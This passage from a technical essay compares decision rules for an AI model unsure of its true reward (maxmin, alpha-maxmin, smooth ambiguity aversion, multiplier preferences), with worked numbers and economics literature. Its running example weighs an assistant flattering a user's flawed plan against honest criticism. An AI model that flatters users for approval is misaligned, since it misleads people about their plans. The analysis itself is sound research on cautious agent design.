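Maccheroni interprets this as the behavior of a conservative chooser who is unsure how to value the outcomes, and so calculates several expected utilities for each option and judges it by the lowest. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, gives the example of an environmental policy whose results have clear probabilities but unclear economic value. The assistant is in much the same position. It can predict that praise will please the user and leave the flaw in the plan, but it doesn't know how much that outcome is worth.

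If U contains just R1 and R2, Maccheroni's rule gives min_i V_i(π), the pure worst case. If U instead contains the composite rewards w_1R1 + w_2R2 for the weightings in C, the rule gives the same values as maxmin over C, although the two theories start from different conditions.

Cerreia-Vioglio restates Maccheroni's axioms. Besides weak order and continuity, they include a *mixing* axiom, under which any mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. They also require a best outcome, at least as good as every lottery, and mixing each of two lotteries with this outcome in the same proportion must leave their ranking unchanged. The best outcome has the same role as a constant act in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, since every utility function in the set gives it the value 1. Suppose an ideal reply delighted the user and fully helped them, and so was worth 10 under both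 rewards. Mixing it half and half with praise gives (10, 5), and with the default (7, 7). The lowest values are now 5 and 7, each half the lowest value before mixing plus 5, so the default still ranks higher.

Most of the pessimism comes from the mixing axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio proved that without the two conditions on the best outcome, the agent still takes a worst case over utility functions, but it may first apply a different increasing transformation to each expected utility. He also describes a review of about twenty experiments, almost all of which found that people are not indifferent to mixing lotteries. In half of the experiments, most of the violations of indifference were consistent with the axiom. This evidence weakly supports the axiom as a description of people, but has little bearing on how a designer should build an agent.

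Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva point out in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015) that Maccheroni's theory gives even a certain outcome several evaluations. They see this as a limitation for explaining people's attraction to sure amounts of money, and their own model converts each evaluation into a sure amount before taking the lowest. Having several evaluations of a certain outcome is right for candidate rewards, because an assistant can know exactly what it is about to write and still not know whether that text is good. An agent may also be unsure of both the facts and the reward. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) describes a more general maxmin rule in which the preferences in the set can differ in both beliefs and utilities.

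Designers sometimes use a worst case over utility functions without calling it one. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009) proved that maximizing an expected return subject to a limit on risk is equivalent to a maxmin problem over infinitely many utility functions. The same reasoning applies if the assistant must maximize approval while keeping benefit at 3 or more. This is equivalent to maximizing the lowest value of V_1 + λ(V_2 − 3) over all λ ≥ 0. Praise has a benefit of 0, so a large λ makes its value arbitrarily low. The default meets the limit, so its lowest value is its approval score of 4, which is higher than criticism's lowest value of 0.

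A limit on the average loss in the worst cases can be more cautious than it looks. Andrieu and colleagues considered an investor dividing money between a safe asset and a French stock index. Limiting the average loss in the worst 5% of cases corresponded to counting a euro below a threshold 6.6 times as heavily as a euro above it. For the worst 1%, the figure was 22. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, the median weight on losses relative to gains was 2.25.

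### Which axioms suit uncertain rewards

Monotonicity is the easiest axiom to accept. If one policy does at least as well as another under every candidate reward, the agent has no reason to rank it lower. The axiom is also weak, since it allows the pure worst-case rule to rank praise and fainter praise equally. Giving each candidate reward a minimum weight above zero breaks the tie. With minimums of 0.3, praise guarantees 3 and fainter praise guarantees 2.1.

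Weak order is demanding because it requires the agent to rank praise against criticism even though the candidates disagree and nothing in the training data settles the matter. One defence is that the agent has to act anyway. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats maxmin and the unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only when every weighting agrees, as complementary. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva explain that someone who starts with only the unanimous comparisons, and chooses the constant act whenever in doubt, ends up with maxmin preferences. This describes a sensible assistant fairly well, provided it has something like D to fall back on.

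Continuity rules out an agent for which some harm, however unlikely, outweighs any amount of approval. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition therefore has to impose it separately, for example by removing options.

Certainty independence is the doubtful axiom because it relies on options that are worth the same under every candidate. The default, D, counts as constant only because someone decided that 4 points of approval equal 4 points of benefit. If every R2 figure doubles, D is worth (4, 8) and is no longer constant. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the guaranteed values become 3 for praise, 5.4 for criticism and 5.2 for the default, so the agent now criticizes the plan. Maccheroni's version needs only one outcome that has the same value under every candidate, but that outcome must also be the best one under each of them.

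A Bayesian can also accept uncertainty aversion, since a Bayesian is indifferent between equally good options and mixtures of them. But a Bayesian rejects weakening full independence to certainty independence, which allows an agent to strictly prefer a mixture. Whether to allow this preference depends on how much a guarantee matters. A maxmin agent can be sure that its policy has at least the stated expected value whichever weighting in C is right, and that no other available policy has a higher guarantee.

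### The worst case for a policy and for each output

An agent can apply the worst case at two levels. It can work out a policy's value under each candidate and take the lowest, min_i V_i(π). Or it can give each output x the lowest reward that any candidate assigns to it, min_i R_i(x), and then average over the outputs the policy produces. The second method is convenient in training, because the minimum of several reward functions is itself a single reward function, and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize it. It never gives a higher figure than the first:

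E_π[min_i R_i(x)] ≤ min_i E_π[R_i(x)] = min_i V_i(π).

A policy's expected minimum reward, E_π[min_i R_i(x)], is never greater than its worst-case value, min_k V_k(π). For any candidate k and any output x, min_i R_i(x) ≤ R_k(x). Averaging both sides over the policy's outputs gives E_π[min_i R_i(x)] ≤ V_k(π) for every k, including the one with the lowest value. The two figures are equal only when a single candidate gives the lowest reward on every output the policy might produce. The same argument works for totals over a series of outputs and for minimums over a set of weights.

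Averaging gives a policy the same value whether the agent scores it as a whole or output by output, because the agent can use one composite reward. With minimums, the two methods can give different values and lead to different choices. Suppose the assistant answers two requests and has two candidate rewards. Under one policy, the first answer is worth 6 under the first candidate and 2 under the second, and the second answer is worth 2 and 6. The policy totals 8 under either candidate, but adding the minimum for each answer gives only 4. A blander policy gives two answers worth 3 under both candidates, for a total of 6 by either method. The whole-policy rule therefore chooses the first policy, and the output-by-output rule chooses the blander one.

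The output-by-output figure is also a whole-policy minimum, but over a larger set of rewards that includes R1, R2, and every reward that uses R1 for some outputs and R2 for others. These mixed rewards are possible if the requests come from different users, one of whom may want approval and the other benefit, and the lower figure is then the right guarantee. But if the same unknown standard applies to both requests, no mixed reward can be the true one, and the agent that chooses the bland answers loses 2 points whether the true reward is R1 or R2.

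## The case for weighting the worst and the best case

The worst-case rule ignores how well an option might turn out. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he scored each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, and was interested in decisions where there is too little evidence to support any probabilities. George Shackle had suggested something similar in 1949. In his theory, as Machina and Siniscalchi describe it, a person judges an action only by the one possible gain and the one possible loss that strike them most.

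### A single setting for pessimism

Let α, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight on the worst case. (Some authors put it on the best case instead.) Applied to candidate rewards, Hurwicz's criterion gives a policy π the score

α · min_i V_i(π) + (1 − α) · max_i V_i(π).

With α = 1 the rule considers only the worst case, and with α = 0 only the best case. Praise (A) scores 10(1 − α), criticism (B) scores 9(1 − α), and the default (D) scores 4 whatever α is. The agent therefore praises the plan when α is below 0.6 and gives the default answer when α is above 0.6.

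The modern version, *alpha-maxmin* expected utility, does the same with a set C of weightings:

α · min_{w∈C} Σ_i w_i V_i(π) + (1 − α) · max_{w∈C} Σ_i w_i V_i(π).

If C contains every weighting, this rule is the same as Hurwicz's criterion. If the weight on approval ranges only from 0.3 to 0.7, the average value of praise lies between 3 and 7. Praise then scores 7 − 4α, and the agent switches to the default at α = 0.75.

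| α | A, every weighting | A, weights 0.3 to 0.7 | D | Choice, every weighting | Choice, weights 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | A | A |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A | A |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | A or D | A |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 | D | D |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | D | D |

This rule is attractive to a designer who finds maxmin too cautious. One number, α, sets the degree of pessimism, and its effect is predictable because, with C fixed, raising α never makes the agent give up a constant option like D for one whose value varies. Economists like the model for a related reason. They often interpret C as how much ambiguity a person perceives and α as the person's attitude to it, as Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) explain in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*. If that interpretation held for an AI system, one team could decide which rewards are consistent with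 the evidence and another could decide how cautious to be.

### Why only the extremes count

Looking only at the best and worst cases seems crude, but Hurwicz derived this from conditions that look harmless, and Kenneth Arrow later helped him tidy up the result. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version with four conditions:

- Preferences are transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
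- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
- Only the list of utilities matters, not which state has which utility.
- If each of two options has the same utility in two particular states, merging those states into one does not change how the options compare.

With three candidate rewards, one policy could be worth (0, 0, 10) and another (10, 10, 0). Each policy has the same value under the first two candidates, so we can merge those candidates, which leaves (0, 10) and (10, 0). These contain the same utilities in a different order, so the two policies are equally good. Reordering the second policy's values shows that (0, 0, 10) is as good as (0, 10, 10). A policy worth (0, x, 10), with x between 0 and 10, is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10), so it is equally good as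 both and its middle value makes no difference.

Splitting "benefit" into two kinds with the same values changed the averaging agent's choice, but it does not change a Hurwicz agent's, because of the merging condition.

A serious drawback of this rule is that it ignores every value between the worst and the best. As under the pure worst-case rule, a policy worth 10 under nine candidates out of ten, and 0 under the other, ranks no higher than one worth 10 under a single candidate and 0 under the rest. The agent also ranks (0, 10, 10) no higher than (0, 0, 10), although the first is never worse and is sometimes better. Requiring the agent to rank such a policy strictly higher would contradict the four conditions. The post's author came to think that the focus on extremes was too restrictive. One commenter suggested that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight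 the middle cases, and so can have no adequate rule.

A smaller set C brings the middle cases back. In one special case, which Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant studied in 2007, the score is

(1 − δ) · (average under reference weights) + δ · (Hurwicz score),

where δ measures how little the agent trusts the reference weights. With ten equally weighted candidates, δ = 0.4 and α = 0.6, the policy that succeeds under nine candidates scores 7 and the one that succeeds under a single candidate scores 2.2. But with equal reference weights, splitting a candidate can again change the choice.

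### Whether choices reveal α

With two candidates, a short formula shows how α and the size of the set interact. Suppose the weight on approval can lie up to r on either side of some midpoint. A policy's highest and lowest averages are then r · |V_1 − V_2| above and below its average at the midpoint, and its alpha-maxmin score is

midpoint average − (2α − 1) · r · |V_1 − V_2|.

For a given midpoint, choices depend on α and r only through the product (2α − 1)r. This product is 0.1 for an agent with α = 0.6 that allows every weighting (r = 0.5), for an agent with α = 0.75 and weights from 0.3 to 0.7, and for a maxmin agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. All three make the same choices and are indifferent between praise and the default. An observer therefore couldn't tell from these choices whether an agent was slightly pessimistic about a lot of ambiguity or totally pessimistic about a little.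 With only two candidates, any α above one half gives the same choices as maxmin with a narrower set, and α = 0.5 gives the same choices as averaging.

The problem remains with more candidates. Frick and colleagues worked out which combinations of α and C give the same preferences. Unless an agent simply maximizes expected utility, its choices show whether α is above, below or equal to one half, but often not its exact value. Hartmann (2021) proved in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* that the values of α compatible with given preferences form a closed interval. In his example with three states, α can be anything from 5/8 to 1, provided that the radius of C shrinks from 1/4 to 1/16 as α rises.

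Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) tried to recover the set of weightings from an agent's choices. They call one act unambiguously at least as good as another if the agent still finds it at least as good after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act. This holds exactly when the first act has at least as high an expected utility under every weighting in some set, and they gave axioms for α-maxmin with that same set. But Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* (2011) that when there are finitely many states, α-maxmin preferences satisfy these axioms only if α is 0 or 1.

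In the two-candidate case, the agent with α = 0.6 and every weighting chooses like a maxmin agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Its unambiguous comparisons are therefore those on which all weights in that range agree, and relative to this smaller set of weights its α is 1 rather than 0.6. Eichberger and colleagues also give an example in which a continuum of states can satisfy the axioms, but this doesn't help a designer with a finite list of candidates.

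Without uncertainty aversion, Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow rules other than alpha-maxmin. In an example from Hartmann, an agent facing three states ranks acts by their second-best outcome. This rule satisfies the remaining axioms but has no alpha-maxmin form. Hartmann's own axioms characterize alpha-maxmin for each α other than one half, but they contain the value of α, so one must choose α before testing them.

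Frick and colleagues avoid the problem by observing more than choices. Their agent has two rankings: an incomplete one for comparisons it considers beyond dispute, and a complete one for what it chooses when it must. The incomplete ranking follows the unanimity rule over C. A condition called *security-potential dominance* connects the two rankings. One act is more secure than another if it indisputably matches or beats every sure outcome that the other indisputably matches or beats. It has more potential if every sure outcome that indisputably matches or beats it also indisputably matches or beats the other. The agent must choose an act that has both advantages over its rival. In terms of C, an act has both advantages if its lowest and highest expected utilities are both at least as high as its rival's. Together with standard conditions on each ranking, this gives alpha-maxmin with a unique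 C, and a unique α unless C has only one member. An observer might find the indisputable comparisons by checking which choices a person would not pay even a small fee to be able to revise.

In *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry*, Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues (2022) add a different kind of structure by assuming an experiment that repeats forever. A person's bets on the long-run frequency of an outcome then show which distributions matter to their choices. This could suit an assistant with many users if each user's standard came from the same unknown population, but it does not suit an agent with one true reward, because a single fact has no long-run frequency.

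An agent's designer sets α and C and so knows both, whereas an economist sees only choices. But α = 0.6 does not by itself indicate how cautious an agent is, and an auditor who sees only the agent's behaviour may be unable to recover α. Agents that make the same choices now can also choose differently once they update on evidence.

### Extravagant candidates and rejected compromises

Suppose the designer discovers another reward function that fits the training data, under which praise is worth 1,000 and the default is still worth 4. With every weighting allowed, praise now scores 1,000(1 − α), and the agent praises the plan unless α is above 0.996. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) contains a similar case, in which the criterion selects the same option for every α below 944/944.1, or about 0.9999. Candidates with such extreme rewards are easy to construct,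 because training data don't limit what a reward function assigns in new situations. A maxmin agent avoids this problem, because adding a candidate can lower an option's worst case but never raise it.

Shackle's theory partly solves this problem by making a possible gain less attractive the more surprising it would be. The designer could do something similar by capping the new candidate's weight at 0.01. Praise would then be worth at most 19.9 on average, and the agent would switch to the default at an α of about 0.8. However, the designer would have to judge how plausible the candidate is, which Hurwicz's criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

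An intermediate α can also make an agent reject a sensible compromise. Suppose there are three candidate reward functions, and the assistant can give advice worth (10, 0, 0), advice worth (0, 10, 0), or a compromise worth (5, 5, 0). If every weighting of the candidates is allowed and α = 0.6, the first two score 4 each and the compromise scores 2. The compromise has the same values as an equal mixture of the other two, so an uncertainty-averse rule would score it at least 4. It scores lower here because its best case is half as good and its worst case is still 0. The same happens at any α below 1, so even an agent that puts 90% of the weight on the worst case would choose advice that does well under only one candidate over advice that does moderately well under two.

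Hartmann shows that, for α above one half, whenever the rule rejects a compromise in this way, it must favour a compromise between the mirror images of the same options. Here the mirror images are worth (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 10) and score 4 each, while their compromise, worth (5, 5, 10), scores 7. The agent hedges when hedging raises the worst case and gambles when hedging would leave the worst case unchanged. That may suit an investor who wants a chance of a large win, but it is strange in a system whose designer introduced α to make it cautious.

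### How a designer could choose α

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that Thomas Strat interpreted α as the chooser's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. For candidate rewards, this interpretation leads to inconsistent beliefs. With α = 0.6, the assistant would judge praise as if benefit had a 60% chance of being the true reward, and criticism as if approval had a 60% chance. The assistant would then be a milder version of Paranoid Perry, who believed that nature turns against whatever he bets on.

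A designer could instead infer α from a judgement about one case. If a steady 4 seems exactly as good as an option worth 10 or 0, then α is 0.6 when C contains every weighting and 0.75 when the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. This makes the designer's attitude explicit. But the judgement assumes that points of approval and benefit are comparable, and a designer who made it with two candidates in mind may not accept what the same α implies for ten.

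The last option is to try several values of the weight and keep the one that works best. *Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) does this for a robot planner that uses Hurwicz's criterion when it has too few samples to predict the outcomes of its actions. In the simulation, a boat with a damaged rudder must reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid, avoiding reefs at the edges, while the wind in each cell may shift. Over 500 trials with random starting points and goals, the planner with a moderate weight earned up to about 10% more reward than a standard planner that ignores ambiguity. With a fully pessimistic weight it could earn much less than the standard planner, and with a fully optimistic one it took too many risks. The boat also spent more time in the reefs as the weight on the best case rose.

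Some of the benefit of optimism came from exploration. In a separate demonstration, a pessimistic agent sometimes had to plan 100 steps ahead to find a distant goal, while more optimistic agents planning only 10 steps ahead moved towards uncertain areas and learned from them. The criterion was also convenient because a planner with little confidence in its model needed only the highest and lowest possible rewards. Outcomes in between could not affect the score.

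These results concern ambiguity about the world, since the boat's reward function was fixed and known. Beard and colleagues could therefore measure how well each setting of α did. A designer whose assistant is unsure whether approval or benefit counts has no such measure, because a setting that leads to praise looks excellent if approval counts and useless if benefit does. The designer could test α on past cases in which people eventually settled which candidate reward was right. But a large enough collection of such cases would also show how often each kind of candidate was right, and an averaging agent could use those frequencies as its weights.

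## The case for smooth ambiguity aversion

A designer may have a rough idea of how likely each candidate reward is without trusting it enough to average. Maxmin makes little use of such an idea, because an implausible weighting counts as much as a plausible one once both are in the set. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the rough probabilities and adds caution separately. The agent considers several probability distributions p_1, p_2 and so on, and gives each p_j a probability μ_j of being the right one. The μ_j are *second-order* probabilities, meaning probabilities about probabilities. The value of an act f is

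Σ_j μ_j · φ(EU_{p_j}(f)),

where φ is an increasing function. The agent works out the act's expected utility under each distribution, applies φ to each result, and takes the average.

If φ is concave (its curve flattens as it rises), a gain in expected utility under one distribution does not fully offset an equal loss under another. The agent therefore dislikes acts whose expected utility varies across distributions, which is the model's definition of ambiguity aversion.

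Suppose that φ is the square root in the assistant example and that there are two equally likely distributions, one assigning probability 1 to approval being the true reward and the other assigning probability 1 to benefit. Praise (A) scores ½√10 + ½√0, or about 1.58, which is the square root of 2.5, so it is as good as a guaranteed reward of 2.5. Criticism (B) is as good as a guaranteed 2.25, and the default (D) is worth 4, so the agent chooses D.

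Klibanoff and colleagues proved that when φ is linear, the rule merges the distributions into one and takes an ordinary average. As φ becomes increasingly concave, the agent's ranking approaches maxmin, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the distributions that have positive probability. The table gives the sure value that is as good as praise, first with the two distributions above and then with two equally likely distributions that put probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 on approval.

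| φ(x) | A, each distribution certain | A, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (averaging) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| √x | 2.5 | 4.79 | 4 |
| ln x | 0 | 4.58 | 4 |
| −1/x | 0 | 4.2 | 4 |
| −1/x² | 0 | 3.9 | 4 |
| maxmin limit | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Unlike alpha-maxmin, this rule counts the candidates between the best and the worst. With ten equally weighted candidates and the square root, a policy worth 10 under nine candidates and 0 under the rest is as good as a sure 8.1, while a policy worth 10 under only one is as good as a sure 0.1. A concave φ also limits the influence of candidates that assign very large values. Suppose the earlier candidate that values praise at 1,000 has a weight of 0.01, and approval and benefit split the remaining weight equally. An averaging agent then values praise at nearly 15, whereas the square-root agent values it at about 3.5 and still chooses the default.

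The rule is also convenient to compute with, because a smooth φ gives a smooth score, while a maxmin score has kinks where one distribution replaces another as the worst. In *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) adapted the model to machine learning, for cases where a designer is unsure which distribution the data come from. They used gradient methods to optimize an approximation of the model.

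### Separating beliefs from attitudes

As Bariletto and colleagues point out, the size of a maxmin agent's set reflects both how much ambiguity the agent faces and how much it dislikes ambiguity. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, an economist wants to know how the best employment contract changes if the worker is more averse to ambiguity than the firm but has the same information about output. Under maxmin, the economist has to give the worker a different set, and no known result shows how to do this without also changing the information the set represents. If the set represents information alone, the firm and worker must have the same extreme attitude. In the smooth model, they share μ and the worker has a more concave φ.

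Three main axioms produce the rule:

- Among lotteries with known odds, the agent maximizes expected utility, with a utility function u.
- Among bets on which distribution is right, it also maximizes expected utility, with probabilities μ and a utility function v that may differ from u.
- It ranks an act as it would rank a particular bet of this kind. Under each distribution, the bet pays the sure amount that the agent would accept in place of the act if it knew that distribution to be right.

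The function φ converts a utility into the equivalent sure amount and then applies v to it, so φ(x) = v(u⁻¹(x)). It is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, which means the agent is more cautious about which distribution is right than about a lottery with known odds. For example, a manager might guess that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, but treat that 20% more cautiously than a 20% chance in a fair lottery. A further axiom keeps u and v fixed when the agent's information changes, so φ describes the agent rather than the information it has.

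The smooth rule generally violates certainty independence, the maxmin axiom about mixing with constant acts. If we add 10 points to every value in the example, praise is worth (20, 10), which the square-root agent finds as good as a sure 14.6, and the default is worth 14. The agent now praises the plan, because the square root bends less at higher values. Adding the same constant everywhere would not change the choice of an averaging or a maxmin agent. The smooth rule's sensitivity to the constant is plausible for a person, since someone already well off may worry less about ambiguity, but it is awkward for a reward function, because the zero point is often arbitrary and the designer would have to choose it deliberately. The only non-linear φ that avoids the problem is the exponential, which leads to the multiplier preferences discussed in the next section.

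### When each distribution is certain of one reward

If each distribution puts all its weight on a single candidate, the expected utility in the first step is just V_i(π), and the rule becomes

Σ_i w_i φ(V_i(π)).

This is expected utility with φ(V_i) as the utility. The square root turns the values of A, B and D into (3.16, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and the agent averages the results. It obeys the sure-thing principle across candidates, since a value that two policies share under one candidate adds the same amount to both scores. An agent that averaged the original values could never choose D, but this one can because φ has changed them. Soares recommended much the same thing when he said that caution belongs in the conversion of outcomes into utility. If we treat each V_i as the outcome, the agent is risk averse about value.

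The rule treats ordinary chance differently from uncertainty about the reward, however, because each V_i averages over chance before φ applies. Suppose criticism were worth 10 under benefit, so that the values of praise and criticism were (10, 0) and (0, 10). A third option is worth 10 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whichever reward is true, so its values are (5, 5). With equal weights, the square-root agent finds the coin option as good as a sure 5 and each of the others as good as a sure 2.5. This is the pattern of preferences in Ellsberg's two-urn example, and no single set of probabilities explains it. An agent that applied the square root to each final result instead of to each V_i would value all three options at 2.5. So the rule expresses ambiguity aversion only if the agent treats the coin and the unknown reward differently.

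A designer who treats the rule as risk aversion can apply φ to every final result and keep the whole Bayesian theory, including Bayes' rule. But she has to explain why V_i needs adjusting when it was already supposed to measure worth. She also makes the agent cautious about ordinary chance events, for which it may have good frequency data.

If she calls the rule ambiguity aversion, she can leave V_i unchanged and justify the caution by the weak evidence behind the weights. The caution should then fade as that evidence improves, but the formula has no term for the quality of the evidence. Suppose a large survey shows that exactly half of users like this one want approval. The weights are still one half each, so the agent still values praise at 2.5 and chooses the default. An agent averse only to ambiguity would now value praise at 5 and choose it.

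### Epstein's paradox and the reply

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, used urns to raise the same difficulty. One urn contains three balls, one marked r and the other two marked b or g in an unknown mix. A ball drawn from it determines the contents of a second urn. If the ball is marked r, the second urn holds one red, one blue and one green ball; if b, one red and two blue; and if g, one red and two green. When betting on the colour of a ball from the second urn, someone averse to ambiguity would prefer the known odds, as with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. Epstein argued that the same person should make the corresponding choices when betting on the labels, and if anything more firmly, since less is known about them. But a bet on the label is a bet on which distribution is right, and the model's second axiom requires expected utility for such bets,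 which rules these choices out.

Two variations challenge the separation of beliefs from attitudes. In one, the first urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them marked r, and the agent then learns that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. A bet on b should become more attractive. But the three labels seemed equally likely before the news and still do, so μ has not changed and only a change in φ could explain the new attitude. If φ can change like this, economists have no good reason to use laboratory measurements of it to explain stock prices, as several have done. In the other variation, someone announces that μ gives the actual proportions in the first urn. No ambiguity remains, but μ and φ are unchanged, so the agent stays just as cautious. Epstein regards this as a mistake in handling known probabilities. Whether ambiguity-averse people also make this mistake is discussed later,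 along with whether an artificial agent should share their attitude.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had described the states too coarsely. Learning about the labelled urn has to rule out some possibilities, so each distribution should stand for one possible composition of that urn and give the odds for both the label and the colour. Their version has six labelled balls, two marked r, so there are five possible compositions. If φ is the square root and the five are equally likely, a bet on label b is as good as a known 25% chance, and a bet on blue is as good as a known 31.2% chance. A bet on red or on r has a known 33.3% chance. The agent is now averse to ambiguity about both urns, and more so about the labels, as Epstein wanted. Learning changes μ but not φ. If the agent learns that at least one ball is marked b and at least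 one g, two compositions drop out and the bet on blue becomes as good as a 32.7% chance. If it learns the exact composition, only one distribution remains and the agent maximizes expected utility.

Epstein had anticipated this argument and objected that the second axiom becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can redescribe the states whenever someone violates it, especially when the labelled urn exists only in the chooser's mind. For urns, this objection seems to have a good answer. The states must include all the information the chooser has, which one can settle before seeing any choices, and an experimenter can test the axiom whenever both urns are real.

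Whether the reply works for candidate rewards depends on what the intermediate distributions would mean. If an assistant serves many users, "30% of users want approval" and "70% of users want approval" are genuine rival hypotheses. An agent that finds them equally likely values praise at 4.79 with the square root, and a survey showing that the true figure is one half raises this to 5, so the reply works in this case. If there is only one true reward, it is hard to say what would make a weight of 0.3 right and 0.7 wrong. Finding out that approval was the true reward would not settle the matter, because that is possible under both weightings.

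Denti and Pomatto make this distinction precise in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*. They call a set of distributions *identifiable* if knowing the state of the world would reveal which distribution is true. Distributions that each put probability 1 on one candidate meet this condition, as do hypotheses about frequencies in an infinite series of users, but weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on a single fact do not. They consider second-order beliefs problematic when they only express confidence in other beliefs, because it is hard to see what evidence could reveal them and there is no clear reason to stop at the second order. A designer with one true reward can therefore use only Σ_i w_i φ(V_i(π)), and Epstein's criticism applies to her agent, which cannot respond to better evidence for the same weights.

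Epstein's other experiment involves two urns filled independently with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. He thought a half-and-half mixture of bets on red from each urn should be no better than either bet alone, because neither bet offsets the other. Maxmin gives the same result, but a strictly concave φ makes the mixture better. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this as ordinary diversification, since the mixture halves the exposure to each unknown, and they cite some experimental support from Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji. Their view suits a cautious assistant. With three equally weighted candidates, the square-root agent values advice worth (5, 5, 0) twice as highly as advice worth (10, 0, 0), while the pure worst-case rule ranks them equal and alpha-maxmin can prefer the second.

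### What the designer has to supply

Epstein notes that maxmin needs only a set of distributions, whereas the smooth model also needs probabilities μ over the set and a function φ. Denti and Pomatto proved that an observer can infer both μ and φ from choices among ordinary acts when the distributions are identifiable. Their theorem requires a continuum of distributions, so it does not cover a short list of candidates.

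Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025) give conditions for recovering an investor's beliefs and attitudes from their purchases in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, along with an example in which two different sets of preferences lead to the same purchases. For one version of the model, they use an asset whose odds are the same under every distribution, because the choice between it and a safe asset depends only on the investor's attitude to risk. An auditor of an AI system could similarly offer the system options whose odds do not depend on which reward is true.

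The need for weights is a more serious problem, because the reason for using maxmin was that the agent had no basis for choosing any. The smooth rule's result also still depends on how the candidates are counted. If the designer splits benefit into two candidates and puts 1/3 on each of the resulting three, the value of criticism for the square-root agent rises from 2.25 to 4, the same as the default.

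A concave φ does make small errors in the weights less important in this example. An averaging agent switches from criticism to praise when the weight on approval passes 0.47, so two designers who both think the weight is about one half could build agents that do opposite things. The square-root agent chooses the default at any weight on approval from about 0.34 to 0.63. If a designer cannot narrow the weight to a range that small, she cannot use the smooth rule to determine what the agent should do, whereas maxmin over every weighting still selects the default.

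## The case for penalizing departures from reference weights

A maxmin agent's set has a sharp edge. If the weight on approval can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a weighting with 0.3 on approval counts in full and one with 0.29 doesn't count at all, although no designer could explain the difference. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave axioms for a more gradual rule. The agent considers every probability distribution p over the states, adds a cost c(p) to the act's expected utility under p, and takes the lowest total:

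min_p { EU_p(f) + c(p) }.

Economists call these *variational preferences*. The penalty is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. A heavily penalized distribution determines the value of an act only if the act does very badly under it.

Maxmin is the special case in which the cost is zero for every distribution in a set C and infinite for all others. If C contains only one distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility. Bariletto and colleagues note that the cost can also be a distance from a reference distribution, the agent's best guess, so that distributions further from it count for less.

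Variational preferences satisfy five of the six maxmin axioms. The exception is certainty independence, under which mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes their ranking. Variational preferences satisfy only a weaker version of this axiom. If the agent prefers f to g when it mixes each with a constant act x, it must still prefer f when another constant act y replaces x in the same proportion. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that adding the same amount to every utility still cannot change the ranking, but shrinking or stretching all the utilities by the same factor can.

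### The exponential formula

The best-known variational rule comes from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, macroeconomists who wanted decisions to hold up even if their model of the economy was somewhat wrong. In their *multiplier preferences*, published in 2001, the agent has reference weights q_i and pays for departures from them in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

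c(p) = θ · Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i).

The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The number θ measures how much the agent trusts q, since a large θ puts a heavy penalty on departures from q.

The minimum has a simple formula. For a policy with values V_i, define

Z = Σ_i q_i exp(−V_i/θ) and p*_i = q_i exp(−V_i/θ) / Z.

The p*_i add up to one, so they are a possible weighting. Taking logarithms of their definition gives V_i = θ log q_i − θ log p*_i − θ log Z. If we put this in place of V_i in Σ_i p_i V_i + c(p), the terms in log q_i cancel and leave

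θ · Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p*_i) − θ log Z.

The first term is θ times the divergence of p from p*, so it is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. The lowest total is therefore

−θ log Σ_i q_i exp(−V_i/θ),

and p* is the worst-case weighting. It starts from the reference weights and tilts them towards the candidates under which the policy does badly.

The table applies the formula to the assistant that must choose between praising a flawed plan (A), criticizing it (B) and giving default guidance (D). Approval and benefit have equal reference weights.

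| θ | A | B | D | Worst-case weight on approval for A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | D |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 4 | 0.01 | D |
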